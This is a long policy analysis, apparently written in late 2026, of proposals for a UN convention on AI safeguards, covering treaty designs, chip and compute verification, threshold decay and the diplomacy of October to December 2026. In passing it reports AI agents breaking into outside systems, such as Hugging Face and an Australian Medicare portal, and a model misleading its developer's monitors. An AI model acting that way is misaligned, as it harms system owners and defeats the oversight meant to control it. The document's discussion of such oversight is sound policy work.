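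AI also creates work, so job losses alone don't show its net effect on employment. Goldman estimates that construction jobs tied to data centres are 319,000 above trend. Subtracting these jobs from the losses would be misleading, because a laid-off graphic designer is unlikely to become an electrician on a building site, and much of the construction work is temporary. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, which is low by historical standards, but employers cut 6,000 jobs that month and hiring had stalled, HRD America reported. Neither figure separates the effect of AI from the effects of interest rates, trade and other factors.

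Studies that try to isolate AI's effect on work disagree. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used American payroll records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs since late 2022, with no similar fall among older workers in the same jobs. Humlum and Vestergaard, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found almost no effect on earnings or hours. Both studies could be right if firms first respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners and leave existing staff alone. Both largely predate the agents that were doing a day or more of skilled software work by late 2026.

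So far, this evidence shows pressure on particular groups, which falls well short of "pervasive" disruption. Balakrishnan was more careful about jobs in his conversation with Rudd than in his speech. According to IANS, he expected AI to change the tasks people do at work but was less certain that any particular job would disappear.

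## What a treaty on AI safeguards would have to contain

Singapore does not appear to have published a draft of its "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". The best guides to what a draft might contain are Balakrishnan's speech and the AI treaties that researchers have proposed, which range from a loose framework to a halt on training more capable models.

### Published proposals

The closest match in form is the framework convention that two legal researchers, Villalobos and Maas (2024), proposed in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*. Its scope would be very wide, from banned uses and safety standards to emergency response and the sharing of AI's benefits. It would contain general commitments where governments disagree and detailed duties from the start where they agree. The parties would have to negotiate a list of protocols, perhaps by set dates, and an institution would check compliance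 immediately. To enforce the treaty through economic pressure, countries could make access to their markets, or to some of AI's benefits, depend on meeting its standards. The proposal is a treaty design and contains no articles or numbers.

In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) proposed a treaty covering models that take more than a set amount of computing to train. Auditors would examine each model, the developer's information security and how the company is run. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the work and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. This proposal is probably the closest to what Balakrishnan asked for, because development would continue under conditions. Singapore's Parliament would have to give the country's own institute the power to pause development. A protocol would also have to settle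 which institute's view prevailed if two disagreed about a pause.

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a 2024 Canadian think-tank paper by Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, proposed a framework convention with a protocol on AI safety. Under this proposal, companies could not develop models above a "tolerable" level of risk, and only an international laboratory could. Above an "unacceptable" level, nobody could develop a model until adequate means of control existed.

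*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed text and also the strictest. Written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that fears AI far more capable than people would cause human extinction, it sets out a treaty article by article. The treaty would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic calculations that chips perform. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to submit its code and data beforehand, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve the run in writing.

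Each country would also have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (worth about US$500,000 in 2025) into declared facilities. It would have to update a register of these chips every 90 days. Because better methods can make up for fewer chips, the draft also bans research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train.

Penalties in this draft range from extra monitoring and the surrender of chips to economic sanctions, and as a last step, members could disrupt a project themselves. The United States and China would form the first governing council, and each would have a veto. A surprise inspection would need the council's consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a surprise inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's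 council vote to stop it.

Balakrishnan opposed a halt and wanted every state to have a meaningful stake, so he could hardly adopt this treaty as it stands. The proposal concedes that governments do not yet have the will to agree to it, and a web version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, says its drafters are not well versed in international law. But a treaty that allowed development to continue could still use many of its ways of checking compliance.

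### What fits the framework and what needs a protocol

The table sorts Singapore's demands into those that a framework convention could contain and those that need a further agreement. Incident reporting comes from the Call for Control, which Singapore signed, and the other demands come from Balakrishnan's speech.

| Demand | Where it fits | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| People remain in charge | Framework | Governments can accept the principle before they agree on details |
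| A meaningful stake for every state | Framework | The first meeting needs rules on seats and votes |
| An institution for technical standards | Framework | Its staff would prepare the protocols |
| Reports of serious incidents | Framework, with an annex | The duty is simple, but the list of incidents will change |
| Testing before deployment | Protocol | Governments must first agree on tests, evaluators and thresholds |
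| Limits on autonomous systems | Protocol | General wording would not tell a developer what to do |
| Means to intervene | Protocol | The methods depend on where a model runs |
| Human control of nuclear weapons | Separate agreement | Only nine states have such weapons |

A treaty's rules on incident reporting could build on existing work. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* summarises a panel at which Mathias Cormann, the head of the OECD, described a voluntary reporting system under the G7's code of conduct for AI developers. He also described a common framework for incident reporting, which could grow into an international response centre.

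Rules on testing are much harder to draft. The protocol would have to specify which models it covers, who tests them and what result stops a release. British government testers have said that their evaluations cannot certify a model as safe. Small changes in a question's wording can also alter a model's score.

Scholefield and colleagues also describe a dispute over who should have to prove what. The researcher Luca Righetti points out that a model that can answer biology questions cannot necessarily help a novice make a weapon. He wants tests convincing enough to justify a pause, such as a randomised trial with non-experts. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who drafted an earlier AI treaty, would instead require developers to produce evidence that their models are safe. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has taken a similar view, comparing AI to medicines and nuclear power stations, according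 to PBS News' *Day 3 of the 2025 United Nations General Assembly* (2025).

Who bears the burden of proof could matter more than the tests themselves. An inconclusive result blocks a release if developers must prove safety, but allows it if governments must prove danger. Such results are common. The trial by Hong and colleagues, which is close to what Righetti had in mind, found no significant benefit to novices but could not rule out a moderate one.

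The protocol would have to turn "clear limits on what autonomous systems can do" into a list. It might bar agents from copying their own weights, using login details that nobody gave them, altering the record of their actions, or doing anything irreversible without a person's approval. The duty to keep a means of intervention would have to differ for open-weight models. Developers can't recall these models, so the protocol could only set conditions before release.

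### How the ITU and the IAEA work

Balakrishnan mentioned the two agencies together as setters of common technical standards, but they do very different work.

The ITU's firmest rules are its Radio Regulations, a treaty that divides the radio spectrum among uses such as broadcasting, mobile phones and satellites. Governments revise the treaty at a conference every three to four years. A government that registers a frequency under the ITU's procedures gains a recognised right to protection from interference. The agency's other technical standards are mostly recommendations, which become compulsory only where a national law adopts them. Manufacturers follow its H.264 standard for compressing video, for example, because customers expect any phone to play any file.

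The ITU cannot fine anyone, but it seldom needs to, because a country that ignores the frequency plan is likely to disrupt its own signals as well as its neighbour's. It can do little about deliberate interference, however. In 2024 its radio board asked Russia to stop disrupting European satellites but could not make it comply.

Companies would have a similar reason to adopt common ways of identifying AI agents or reporting test results. But a developer that skips a safety test suffers no immediate harm and may reach the market sooner. The ITU is therefore a good model for setting measurement standards but a poor one for making developers run the tests.

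Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the IAEA, whose inspectors check the declarations by counting fuel assemblies, weighing containers and taking samples. Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container. The IAEA has more than 23,000 seals in place and over 1,400 surveillance cameras, according to agency figures that Scher and colleagues quote. It also sets a threshold for how much missing material matters, which for plutonium is 8 kilograms, roughly the amount from which a country could make a bomb.

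Inspectors can miss a secret site if they visit only declared ones, as the IAEA learned from Iraq's hidden nuclear programme in 1991. In 1997 the agency produced a model agreement that gives inspectors wider access, and more than 140 states have since accepted it. The agency still depends on governments to act on what it finds. In 1993, after receiving intelligence about suspected sites in North Korea, it asked to inspect them. North Korea refused, and tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006.

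The IAEA also offers a compromise between a council of two powers and Balakrishnan's wish to give every state a stake. Its 35-member board reserves some seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and the full membership elects the rest. Russell suggested a third model, the UN's aviation agency, which audits how well each government supervises its airlines instead of inspecting every airline itself. An AI institution could begin by auditing national regulators in the same way, with a fairly small staff.

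### What inspectors could check instead of uranium

Nuclear accounting works because removing material leaves a shortfall. If a plant receives 100 kilograms and inspectors can find only 92, someone has to explain the other eight. Model weights are a computer file, and copying them leaves the original unchanged, so even a perfect count of a company's models would not reveal a theft. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes and fits on a portable drive.

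The comparison also fails politically. IAEA inspections are compulsory mainly for countries that have given up nuclear weapons, while the five nuclear-armed members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty accept limited inspections voluntarily. An AI treaty would instead have to concentrate on the two countries with the most advanced technology. Arms control between the superpowers is a better precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1991 to inspect each other's missile bases, and carried out hundreds of visits in the first few years.

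Inspectors would have to check things that are harder to copy than model weights, and chips are the easiest of these to count. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, and a frontier developer needs thousands of them. Scher and colleagues propose that each government declare where its large clusters are and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Tracking only new chips would not be enough, because a country could train a model on old ones it had never declared. A chip register would affect Singapore more directly than most rules on frontier models would, because the country is a trading hub with many data centres.

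Inspectors would also have to check data centres. Large ones use so much electricity and give off so much heat that they are hard to hide, but an inspector can't easily tell from outside whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one for customers. One option is to connect the chips with slow cables, which would make large-scale training impractical because training has generally needed much faster connections than running a model does. Militaries and intelligence agencies would resist any visit. The draft allows less intrusive checks at their sites, but governments may then suspect one another of hiding forbidden work there.

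Training runs leave records that inspectors can test. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests repeating part of the computation, for example to check that a developer has kept dangerous knowledge out of its training data, as agreed. If the results did not match the records, the developer would have to explain the discrepancy. Evaluators could also rerun a company's safety tests, which would require access to the model but not a copy of it.

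Limits on what agents may do are harder to verify, because a breach happens while someone is using a finished model. *Mechanisms to Verify* describes chips that would work only if an internationally approved program had screened the model's inputs and outputs, and estimates that such chips are one to four years away. But a model could mislead the screening program, as Mythos 5 misled some of Anthropic's monitors.

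*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes building the checks into the chips. States would agree to add special hardware to much of their stock of data-centre chips and use it to show one another that they are following the rules. Other states would punish a breach, since the hardware would not, perhaps by ceasing to comply themselves. According to Scher and colleagues, remote monitoring is probably not yet secure enough to rely on, so for now a treaty would need inspectors on site.

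Imperfect checks can still be useful. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a cheating country may refuse to cooperate, so inspectors might never observe the violation itself. But other governments would notice the refusal and could respond to it.

### A computing threshold and how it ages

Most treaty proposals use training compute, the number of operations needed to train a model, to decide which models to regulate. As a rule of thumb, training compute is about 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are essentially the model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

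Take a model with 200 billion active parameters, meaning those it uses for any one token, and 20 trillion tokens of training data:

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, so it would cover this model. A 2023 American executive order, which Trump has since revoked, required reports only above 10²⁶ operations and would not have covered it. The treaty drafts that Scholefield and colleagues compare start regulating at thresholds between 10²¹ and 10²⁵, so all of them would cover it. Scher and colleagues' proposal would ban it, because its training took 24 times their limit.

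Governments could detect such a run because finishing it in a practical time would take many chips. It would take about 70 days on 10,000 H100 chips working at 40% of their rated speed, but about 120 years on 16, the most that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored.

But the threshold would soon become outdated. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better training methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to about a third of the previous year's amount. If that continued, a developer could match the example model with 8 × 10²⁴ operations after one year, which is below the EU's threshold. After three years it would need about 9 × 10²³, which is below the limit in their draft too. Progress can also be sudden. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about as much compute as two years of typical progress.

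For example, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, less than a third of the EU's threshold, yet Scher and colleagues counted it as near the state of the art in August 2025.

Officials can lower the threshold, and proposals for how often they should review it range from once a year to every couple of months. But each cut brings in more small developers and harmless models. If the cuts continued long enough, inspectors would have to watch ordinary home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider unacceptable and possibly unworkable. This is their main reason for wanting to restrict research too.

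A limit based on a model's initial training also misses gains made later. Developers improve finished models with further training on particular tasks, which the rule of thumb leaves out unless regulators add it to the total. Without more training, users can give a model better tools, let it work longer on a problem, or run many copies together. The 700 OpenAI agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face were dangerous partly because they cooperated, and training compute doesn't measure cooperation. Scher and colleagues set a separate limit of 10²³ operations for further training of existing models, but no limit on how people prompt them.

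No one can yet reliably predict a model's abilities before it is trained, so compute is still the most practical way to decide which developers to inspect. It is best used as a first filter. A developer above a compute threshold would have to notify the authorities and have its model tested, and the results would determine which safeguards the model needed. A protocol could also cover smaller models that show a dangerous ability, but someone would have to test those too.

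### Whether a treaty would come too late

Critics say treaties take too long for a technology that changes every few months. The table applies the intervals from the climate and cybercrime conventions to a hypothetical case in which the General Assembly opened talks in January 2027.

| Stage | At the climate convention's pace | At the cybercrime convention's pace |
|---|---|---|
| Governments adopt the convention | June 2028 | January 2032 |
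| The convention enters into force | April 2030 | March 2034 at the earliest |
| Governments adopt a first protocol | January 2034 | No precedent yet |
| The protocol enters into force | March 2041 | No precedent yet |

The March 2034 date is optimistic because it assumes that all 37 ratifications the cybercrime convention still lacked had arrived on 5 December 2026, followed by the 90-day wait. The dates for the first protocol matter most because it would contain the testing rules. Even if governments matched the pace of the climate talks for the convention and then that of the ozone talks for the protocol, they would not adopt testing rules until December 2030.

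If training methods kept improving threefold a year, by January 2034 a developer could match the example model with about 10²² operations, which sixteen H100s can do in roughly a week. Seven years is a long time to extrapolate any trend, but a protocol that arrived then with a threshold from 2027 would be close to useless.

Framework conventions may be especially prone to delay. Villalobos and Maas cite the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück's argument that governments choose a framework because they are deadlocked, so the later protocols will be hard to negotiate too. The biodiversity convention fits this pattern, since its first two protocols took effect 10 and 21 years after the convention did.

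Governments can agree on a treaty quickly when its subject is narrow, though. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, they adopted a convention on the early notification of nuclear accidents that September, and it took effect in October. It required little beyond prompt warning and information, and the IAEA already existed to host the talks and pass on the warnings. Governments could probably conclude a short treaty on reporting AI incidents almost as quickly if they were equally alarmed. A treaty on testing would take longer because they would first have to agree on the tests.

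Another reply is to adopt interim measures. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed a common framework for evaluating frontier models, which governments could adopt without a treaty. Guterres suggested in November 2026 that countries could start with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Common tests would be useful even without a treaty, and would save time if one followed. But a company under pressure from rivals could drop a voluntary test when it was most needed.

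Governments can also apply a treaty provisionally, before it enters into force. Some countries applied the 1994 agreement on seabed mining this way for about 20 months. Provisional application could shorten the gap between adopting a convention and using it, but it wouldn't speed up the negotiations. Each government decides whether to take part, some need their parliament's approval first, and a state can usually stop applying the treaty by announcing that it won't join.

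The most useful reply is probably to put the numbers in technical annexes that officials can amend without a new round of ratification. Shipping treaties do this with amendments that take effect on a set date unless enough governments object. Amending an annex can still be slow. After the nerve-agent attack in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention added the family of nerve agents used there to the treaty's list of controlled chemicals, and the change took effect in June 2020. At the rate Scher and colleagues use, the compute needed for a given ability would have fallen about twelvefold over those 27 months.

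Their own draft is much quicker. It would let the head of its technical body change a threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk, and the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. That is fast enough, but few governments would accept an international official being able to stop a company's most valuable project overnight.

The objection is therefore strongest against testing rules and limits on autonomy, and much weaker against incident reporting. It also supports passing national laws in the meantime more than it supports refusing to start talks. National rules do not reach developers in other countries, and GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026) warns that uncoordinated rules can fragment. But countries that already test models at home would have less to argue about when they negotiated a protocol.

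### Whether its duties would be too vague

The other common objection is that governments would agree on a framework only by leaving out anything that constrained them. They could promise "appropriate measures" and carry on as before. Villalobos and Maas, who favour a framework, warn that some governments would treat a minimum duty as the most they had to do, and that an institution with no real tasks could give the impression that someone was dealing with the problem. They also note that researchers have partly blamed the climate convention's lack of concrete duties for slow cuts in greenhouse gases.

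Supporters of a general duty reply that it leaves room to learn. When a technology is new, regulators know too little to write good rules, and by the time they know enough, the technology is hard to change. Treaties make this problem worse because they are difficult to amend, so a detailed but mistaken rule could last for decades. A general duty also sets no upper limit, so governments that want stricter rules can pass them at home.

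Their own 2024 suggestion that a convention could ban highly advanced systems capable of "longer-range planning" supports this defence, probably unintentionally. Two years later, companies were selling agents that did a day or more of skilled software work. A treaty with that wording would have either outlawed a large industry or required lawyers to argue that planning over a day does not count as long-range.

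The hybrid design is a better answer, but it depends on governments agreeing on something specific. Villalobos and Maas point to the General Assembly's 2024 resolutions, in which all members supported "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, but an inspector could not use that phrase to decide whether a country had broken the treaty.

Incident reporting is the best candidate for a firm duty from the start. A convention could require each government to make its developers report any case in which a model enters an outside system without permission, and to pass the report to other parties within 72 hours of the company learning of the incident. Google publicly confirmed its incidents about seven weeks after Irregular says it told the developers concerned. Under a 72-hour rule, other governments would have known within days, though Google may have told them privately anyway. The deadline would also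 have let them judge whether the United States had met its commitment.

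## What followed, October to December 2026

In New York in September, Balakrishnan said the United States led China in AI by perhaps six months, and that China was determined not to miss another industrial revolution. Chinese leaders often blame their country's nineteenth-century defeats on its late start in industry, so they are unlikely to settle for second place in AI. A convention that included both countries would have to be acceptable to the United States, which fears losing its short lead, and to China, which intends to catch up.

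Even a brief delay for testing matters when the lead is so short. If only American companies had to wait the full 30 days that Trump's voluntary testing scheme allows, they could lose about a sixth of a six-month lead. If Chinese companies had to wait as long, neither side would gain on the other. That is a good argument for a common rule, but each government would want proof that the other was following it.

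### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Balakrishnan welcomed the talks between the United States and China. After a September summit, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. The table shows what each side released and in what form. The Shenzhen entries come from Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) and Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026).

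| Point | Who stated it | Form |
|---|---|---|
| A dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents | US government, September | American announcement |
| Some "joint guardrails" are needed | Trump, November | His own remark, without details |
| AI should stay "always under human control" | Chinese government, November | China's account of the talks |
| People must always be involved in military decisions made with AI | US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, November | His own remark, missing from every written statement released after the talks |

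Neither summit is known to have produced a signed text on AI. Bessent's point is the most specific of the four and most needs to be written down, because a person could be "involved" by approving each strike, or only by switching on a system that then chooses its own targets. In November 2024 the White House recorded in writing that Joe Biden and Xi had affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That statement was narrower than Bessent's and also had no legal force, but other governments could quote it.

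The incident channel could be more useful than a general promise, because the two governments could use it the next time an AI agent in one country breaks into a system in the other. It depends on each government answering when the other calls. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An earlier government dialogue on AI, which began in Geneva in May 2024, did not become a regular series.

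### What each government was prepared to support

Trump's language softened during the autumn. He had called fears about AI a hoax in September, but in early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, November 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, November 2026).

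The two remarks are consistent if Trump had voluntary guardrails in mind. In September he had hosted American technology executives who agreed to follow a voluntary code of conduct on AI safety, The Express Tribune reported. A binding UN convention would be hard to reconcile with the second remark, and the administration had already objected to writing rules at the UN. When the General Assembly voted on the Scientific Panel in February, the American delegate said that AI governance was "not a matter for the U.N. to dictate", according to WTOP's *UN approves 40 member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). An agreement with China alone would avoid the objection to the UN.

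China voted for the Panel and wants the UN at the centre of AI governance. *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that in October China released the "Xiong'an Vision", which favours rules made through the UN and more cooperation on open-source AI for developing countries. Support for the UN as a venue does not show whether China would let foreign evaluators test its companies' models before release, and China did not sign the Call for Control, which asked for independent testing. China also has its own organisation in Shanghai, through which it can pursue cooperation on terms it prefers.

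China is therefore more likely than the United States to take part in a UN process. Persuading either country to accept limits on its leading companies would be harder, and their positions on such limits may be closer than their speeches suggest.

### A convention without one or both

Mills argues that an international body without the leading AI states would have little effect. The Scientific Panel's count of 107 notable models in 2025 gives a rough idea of how much a convention would fail to cover if only those states stayed out.

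| Who stays out | Models from the remaining countries | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| China | 72 | 67% |
| The United States | 48 | 45% |
| Both | 13 | 12% |

The count weights all notable models equally, so it understates the effect of the United States staying out. Most of the strongest models in late 2026 came from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A convention without the United States could still formally bind China, but China would be unlikely to accept a testing delay that its main rival did not face.

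No nuclear-armed state had joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons when it entered into force in January 2021, and none has given up a warhead because of it. An AI convention among countries that build few frontier models could likewise have little effect on the countries that build most of them. It might also do some harm by taking up the time of officials who could be writing national laws.

Members could also lose out to countries that stayed outside. The 1997 convention against anti-personnel landmines did much good without the United States, Russia or China, because most of the world stopped making and trading the mines. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left it, citing the threat from Russia. A government whose developers were falling behind unregulated rivals might leave an AI convention for a similar reason.

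The main argument for going ahead is that a developer in California needs customers abroad, and countries that buy its models can set conditions even if the United States joins no convention. If the members of a convention all required the same tests, a company would have to run them or give up a large combined market. The EU already sets such conditions for its own market, and a convention would let other countries do the same without each having to write its own tests. Smaller members would gain most because they have little leverage of their own.

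This leverage works poorly on open-weight models and does not reach models that a company uses only inside its own laboratories. Using it could also be expensive for the members. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and restrictions on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. Singapore depends on trade and imported chips, so it would have to take a threat like that seriously.

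Incident reporting depends less on the two powers. When an OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare statistics portal, Australia had strong reason to warn others. A convention could require members to report attacks on systems in their territory, wherever the developer was based. Members would see the damage and perhaps some of the traces the agent left, though the developer would still hold the most useful evidence, the agent's own records.

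Countries can also join late. China and France acceded to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, about 24 years after it opened for signature. By then it had inspectors and established procedures. The comparison is a little too favourable to an AI convention, because the United States and the Soviet Union had been in the nuclear treaty from the start. But waiting for the United States could take a very long time. A change of president might not be enough, because joining would normally require the support of two-thirds of the Senate.

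The United States and China could instead start with an agreement between themselves. In 1963, after years of failed talks, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain took less than two weeks to agree on a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. They then opened it to all states, and more than 100 joined. France and China refused, and France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. The treaty still stopped most of the fallout, because the countries that had done most of the testing had joined. If Washington and Beijing turned their "joint guardrails" into a written agreement and opened it to others, it could do more for safety than a convention with 150 members that included neither of them.

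The other members would then have little say over the text, which is what Singapore wants to avoid.

A convention that neither the United States nor China joined would probably be worth having for incident reports and common conditions on sales, but would do little to limit what frontier developers build. Negotiators could allow for this in the rules on entry into force. The framework could take effect once any 40 or 50 states had joined, and a testing protocol only once its parties accounted for a set share of frontier development, just as the Kyoto Protocol required a set share of emissions. With Kyoto's 55% threshold and the 2025 figures, the United States could block the protocol by itself but China could not. A lower threshold would remove that veto, but the protocol might then take effect without the companies it was written for.

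### 15 October: a compact with technology firms

In a speech on 15 October, Balakrishnan returned to the question of who should write the rules for technology. He argued that a handful of powerful states and large technology firms should not control them, and that small and developing countries should help to shape global norms (Chee, 2026, *Rules governing tech can’t be monopolised by a handful of powerful states*). He also pointed to the growing role of technology companies in conflicts and diplomacy.

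His remedy was a compact between governments, technology firms and the wider international community. According to CNA's *Small states must have say as world shapes new compact* (2026), they would "develop common norms and guardrails" so that people could benefit from faster technology while dealing with its risks.

It is unclear how he meant the compact to relate to the convention. It makes more sense as a support than as a replacement, because companies cannot ratify a UN convention and a compact would not oblige any government to pass a law. A compact could settle practical matters that governments know little about, such as how a developer should report an incident without revealing how to repeat it. Governments could then write the parts that worked into a treaty.

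The UN Global Compact, launched in 2000, is an existing example of the looser form. A company joins when its chief executive sends a letter committing it to ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption, and it must then report on its progress. More than 20,000 companies and other organisations take part, and the UN has expelled thousands for failing to report. Nobody inspects the remaining participants, and expulsion does a company little harm beyond some embarrassment.

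A middle course would bring companies into the treaty's institution. The International Telecommunication Union, one of the two bodies Balakrishnan mentioned in September, admits firms and universities as members that help write its technical standards, but only governments vote on its treaties. An AI institution on that model would get the developers' expertise while governments made the final decisions. Small states would need to fund their own specialists, though, or company engineers would draft most of the standards.

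The danger is that governments might stop at the compact. Sixteen companies had already made voluntary promises in Seoul in 2024, and developers still set their own risk thresholds two years later. A firm that expects binding rules has good reason to sign a weaker agreement first and then argue that the agreement needs time to work.

Teo Chee Hean, chairman of the state investment company Temasek and a former deputy prime minister, took up the theme on 28 October. He said that "polylateral" arrangements, which include companies and non-governmental organisations alongside states, could support cooperation on matters such as AI guardrails while cooperation among states was fraying, according to CNA's *Small countries need more cooperation with companies, NGOs in fractured world* (2026). Teo was not speaking for the foreign ministry, but his remarks show that the idea had support in Singapore's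 establishment beyond Balakrishnan.

### 9 November: the Paris Call

Less than four weeks after the compact speech, France launched the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which was close to what Balakrishnan had described. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026).

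The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The testing promise is weaker than the mandatory tests before deployment that signatories of the Call for Control had asked for in September. "Where appropriate" leaves open who decides, and a developer in a hurry will usually be able to find a reason to skip an outside test.

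The Paris Call is stronger than the Call for Control in one respect, because companies signed it. The Call for Control told developers what to do, but no developer had agreed to it. OpenAI and Anthropic have now publicly accepted outside testing in principle, so they would find it awkward to oppose it outright in a later negotiation.

Google and Meta did not sign, and neither did the United States or China. Models from Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had all broken into outside organisations' systems during 2026, so the promise to share alerts covers only two of the four American developers with a known incident of that kind. Those two may also have needed it less, since Anthropic had already published its own incidents in some detail and OpenAI had let outside investigators read its agents' records.

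French President Emmanuel Macron said in a video message that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed by 23 November, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). If this count is comparable to the earlier one, the number of governments had tripled within two weeks, while the number of companies had barely grown.

Macron also argued that access to markets should depend on accepting the Paris Call's principles. That would turn a voluntary promise into something close to a rule, and a convention without the United States would have to rely on the same pressure. France could not impose this condition alone, because the EU sets the terms for selling AI in its single market. The principles would also need rewriting first, because a customs official or regulator cannot refuse a product for failing a test that was required only "where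 appropriate".

France has run a similar project before. In November 2018 Macron launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, which both governments and companies could sign. The United States joined three years later, under a different president. The call gathered many supporters but created no binding duties.

### 23 November: the Bridgetown summit

The UN and Barbados held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. The Express Tribune reported that Guterres asked governments there to agree within a year on a "principles-based multilateral framework" for managing AI's risks, with independent overseers to check that it was working. He had already asked for the framework on the first day of the General Assembly's debate in September, according to People's Daily's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026), so the deadline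 appears to be the main addition.

Guterres wanted the framework to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, and independent evaluation of advanced models. He also asked for support so that every country could carry these out, allAfrica reported. Most of this overlaps with what Balakrishnan had asked for in September. But Guterres did not call it a convention, and "principles-based" suggests a document that leaves governments to work out the details. A framework can also be voluntary, like the "AI Risk Management Framework" that the American standards agency NIST published in 2023. The request for independent oversight suggests something more binding, because overseers need authority to enter a laboratory or see a model.

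A non-binding framework would be a more realistic goal for one year than a treaty, and a later convention could make its tests compulsory.

The summit's document, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, focused on investment. It urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants proposed regional pools of AI chips to give countries access to a basic level of computing power. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said they had also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

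The day before the summit, the Scientific Panel published a brief that gives a shared interest to governments that want access to AI and those that worry about its dangers. AI models perform far worse in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles, and can also be less safe in them. A country that tests models in its own languages can find failures that a laboratory in California might miss. Funding for local testing would then count as both capacity-building and safety work, which could help a convention win votes.

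Asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, Mottley said yes, and that it should be "a condition of the sale". She also thought a frontier developer should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados.

Mottley's switch would be easier to guarantee than the one Balakrishnan had doubted in September, because it would only cut off service to Barbados, whereas he was talking about control over the AI system itself. A contract or a national law could require this without a treaty. The switch would protect Barbados from a faulty model that Barbadians were using, but not from an agent attacking from a data centre abroad. Barbados would also struggle to insist on such a clause alone, which is another reason for small states to negotiate with developers as a group.

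Guterres asked for a year's work five weeks before he steps down at the end of December. Governments had not yet chosen his successor, who could adopt the deadline or let it lapse. Guterres said he would advise the successor that proper control of AI was necessary for humanity to keep "control of our world".

A Secretary-General can call for a framework, but the General Assembly acts on draft resolutions that governments submit, so at least one state would have to take up the request. A government could do so at the Global Dialogue in May 2027 or during the Assembly's later review of the Global Digital Compact.

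### The Second Committee's vote on AI

Within about a day of the Bridgetown summit, the UN General Assembly's Second Committee approved a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The committee handles economic and development questions and includes all 193 members. The figures come from the UN press release "Second Committee Approves 13 Resolutions, amid Divisions over AI Governance, International Trade", which EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) summarises.

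The press release is dated 25 November, but the vote must have finished by late on 24 November in New York, because Коммерсантъ's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) reported the result at 07:42 Moscow time on the 25th. Russian reports also give 42 abstentions instead of 47.

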